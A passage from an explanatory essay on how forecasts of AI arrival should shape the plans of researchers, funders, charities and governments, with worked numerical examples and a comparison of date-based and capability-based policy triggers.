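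Ord wants people to specialise in different arrival dates so that their combined work covers the whole range. He thinks governments, academics and civil society should do more to prepare for early arrival. He says people who already work on AI risk may have focused too much on early arrival, though he isn't sure because nobody has a full picture of their work.

### Choosing which timelines to act on

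Which date to plan for depends on how much good your work would do if AGI came then, as well as on how likely the date is. Delaney's *What timelines to act on* gives reasons to favor early dates and reasons to favor late ones. If AGI comes early, fewer people will have worked on the problem, so each contributes more, and it's easier to predict which companies and methods will be involved. It's also easier to switch from preparing for an early date to preparing for a late one than the reverse. In favor of late dates, many people in the field are young and will have more influence later, and some work, such as building a movement or negotiating certain treaties, can't be rushed at the end.

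A high risk of catastrophe from early AI can be a reason to focus on either early or later dates. Suppose there is a one in four chance that AI arrives early, and that the risk of catastrophe is 20% if it does and 2% if it arrives later. Early arrival then accounts for 77% of the total risk, which is a reason to concentrate on it. But if catastrophe is nearly certain after an early arrival, extra work on that case may achieve little, and it might be better to concentrate on later dates, when success is more likely.

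Delaney thinks the reasons to focus on early dates are slightly stronger and tentatively suggests planning around the date by which you think there is a 30% chance that AI will have arrived. That date is roughly 2033 on Ord's figures and was around 2028 or 2029 on the forecast Kokotajlo held in March. Delaney calls this approach very simplistic and thinks people at AI companies should focus on earlier dates than school pupils should, even if they all have the same forecast.

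MacAskill and Mia Taylor reach a more mixed conclusion in Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026). They compare scenarios in which AI research is fully automated by 2027, 2035 and 2045. They estimate that, if people avoid an AI takeover, the future is worth 30–50% more in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 scenario, mainly because a small group is less likely to seize power. Reducing takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario would therefore do as much good as reducing it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario.

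MacAskill and Taylor think experienced researchers and policymakers can probably manage that and should focus on the early scenario. Funders may do better to focus on the middle one, because it's hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well quickly. People trying to improve a future without AI takeover should probably focus on dates ten or more years away. MacAskill and Taylor call this a rough research note, and its estimates of the value of whole futures are necessarily speculative. But the differences between types of work seem plausible even if the percentages are wrong.

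Multiplier's *Timelines to what?* drops the deadline altogether. It proposes forecasting when people will make the decisions that matter most for how AI turns out, some of which they have probably made already. This avoids the objection to the point of no return, because importance can be spread over many years. The essay starts from rough estimates by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, then assumes that work is three times as effective if it's aimed at the period before 2029, and a third as effective after 2036:

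| Period | Share of important decisions | Share after adjusting for effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 13% |

The essay uses this to decide whether someone should spend 2027 and 2028 on a master's degree that would make them 40% more effective until the end of 2036. Without the degree, they work through the first three periods, which contain 60% of the important decisions, for a score of 60. With it, they miss the first period but do 1.4 times as much in the next two, for a score of 63, so the degree is slightly better. After the adjustment, skipping the degree is much better, with a score of 87 compared with about 60.

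The adjustment comes from a crude reuse of a 2024 survey, and the essay admits that it could be totally wrong. But the conclusion doesn't need a factor of three. Skipping the degree wins as long as work before 2029 is more than 1.2 times as effective as work in the next two periods. (The essay's author is on leave from a master's degree and probably won't go back.)

### A six-year project under three deadlines

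Suppose that at the start of 2027 a charity can use the same money to fund either a six-year training programme or a short project. The programme is worth 10 units if it finishes before the deadline and nothing if it doesn't, while the short project is certain to be worth 4. The charity's staff agree about how AI will develop but disagree about which event to treat as the deadline.

| Deadline | Median date | Chance it comes after 2032 | Value of the programme | Better choice |
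|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI research no longer needs people | 2030 | 30% | 3 | Short project |
| The charity loses most of its influence over AI | End of 2032 | 50% | 5 | Programme |
| AI produces 10% of world output | 2042 | 85% | 8.5 | Programme |

The programme is the better choice if it has more than a 40% chance of finishing in time. The charity's influence and AI's share of output therefore lead to the same decision, and the staff don't have to choose between them. They do have to decide whether automated AI research would make the programme useless. Under every deadline, the programme would be the better choice if the short project were worth only 2 and the worse one if the short project were worth 9.

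Which deadline to use depends on what the programme teaches. If it trains people to do technical AI research, the right deadline may well be when that research is automated. If it trains judges to handle disputes about AI products, most of their cases will come after AI has spread through the economy. The programme might also keep some of its value after AI research is automated, and if it kept more than a seventh, it would beat the short project even under the earliest deadline.

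*Enough about AI timelines*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that most changes in forecasts don't matter to someone with a strong project, and that a project sensitive to every change is probably too fragile to work on. This is often right. If the chance of finishing in time fell from 85% to 70%, the charity should still fund the programme. But if it fell from 45% to 35%, the charity should no longer fund it, even though nothing would be wrong with the programme itself.

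### Plans tied to dates and plans tied to capabilities

A government could promise to have AI inspectors in place by 2029, or to appoint them once AI can do a specified task. A date is easy to put into a budget, and everyone can tell when it has passed. But if AI improves faster than expected, the inspectors will arrive too late. If it improves more slowly, they may have little to do, and politicians may cut their funding before they are needed.

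A government that ties its plan to a capability doesn't have to forecast the year, but it still has to forecast how fast AI will improve so that it can set the threshold low enough to leave time to respond. Suppose AI becomes dangerous when its 50% time horizon reaches 1,000 hours (an invented figure). If horizons double every four months and new rules take 18 months to come into force, the government has to start 4.5 doublings earlier, at about 44 hours. If horizons then start doubling every two months, AI will reach 1,000 hours nine months before the rules are ready.

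Someone also has to decide whether AI has reached the threshold. That can be hard even with inside access, as METR found with Anthropic's threshold for automated research. People who would lose money if AI crossed a threshold have a reason to say it hasn't, which might have been a problem for OpenAI and Microsoft if their AGI clause had ever taken effect. The government might also test the wrong ability. A threshold based on software tasks would give no warning of Kokotajlo's scenario in which AI is good at persuasion and little else.

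The same choice comes up when deciding how to end a restriction. Ord told Wiblin that he prefers a moratorium on superintelligence to a pause, because a pause suggests that development will resume automatically. With a moratorium, society would have to decide there was a compelling case for lifting it. He accepts that this could backfire if many developers gathered just below the threshold while computing power accumulated, ready to race as soon as the moratorium ended. A fixed end date would also let developers prepare for a race, and they would know when it would start.

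A government can tie some measures to dates and others to AI capabilities. Hiring inspectors and drafting laws take a long time however fast AI improves, and cost relatively little if it improves slowly, so it makes sense to start them on a fixed date. Stopping a company from training a model could be very expensive if the model is harmless, so there is a better case for making that depend on a test of its capabilities, though the inspectors have to be in place before anyone can run the test.
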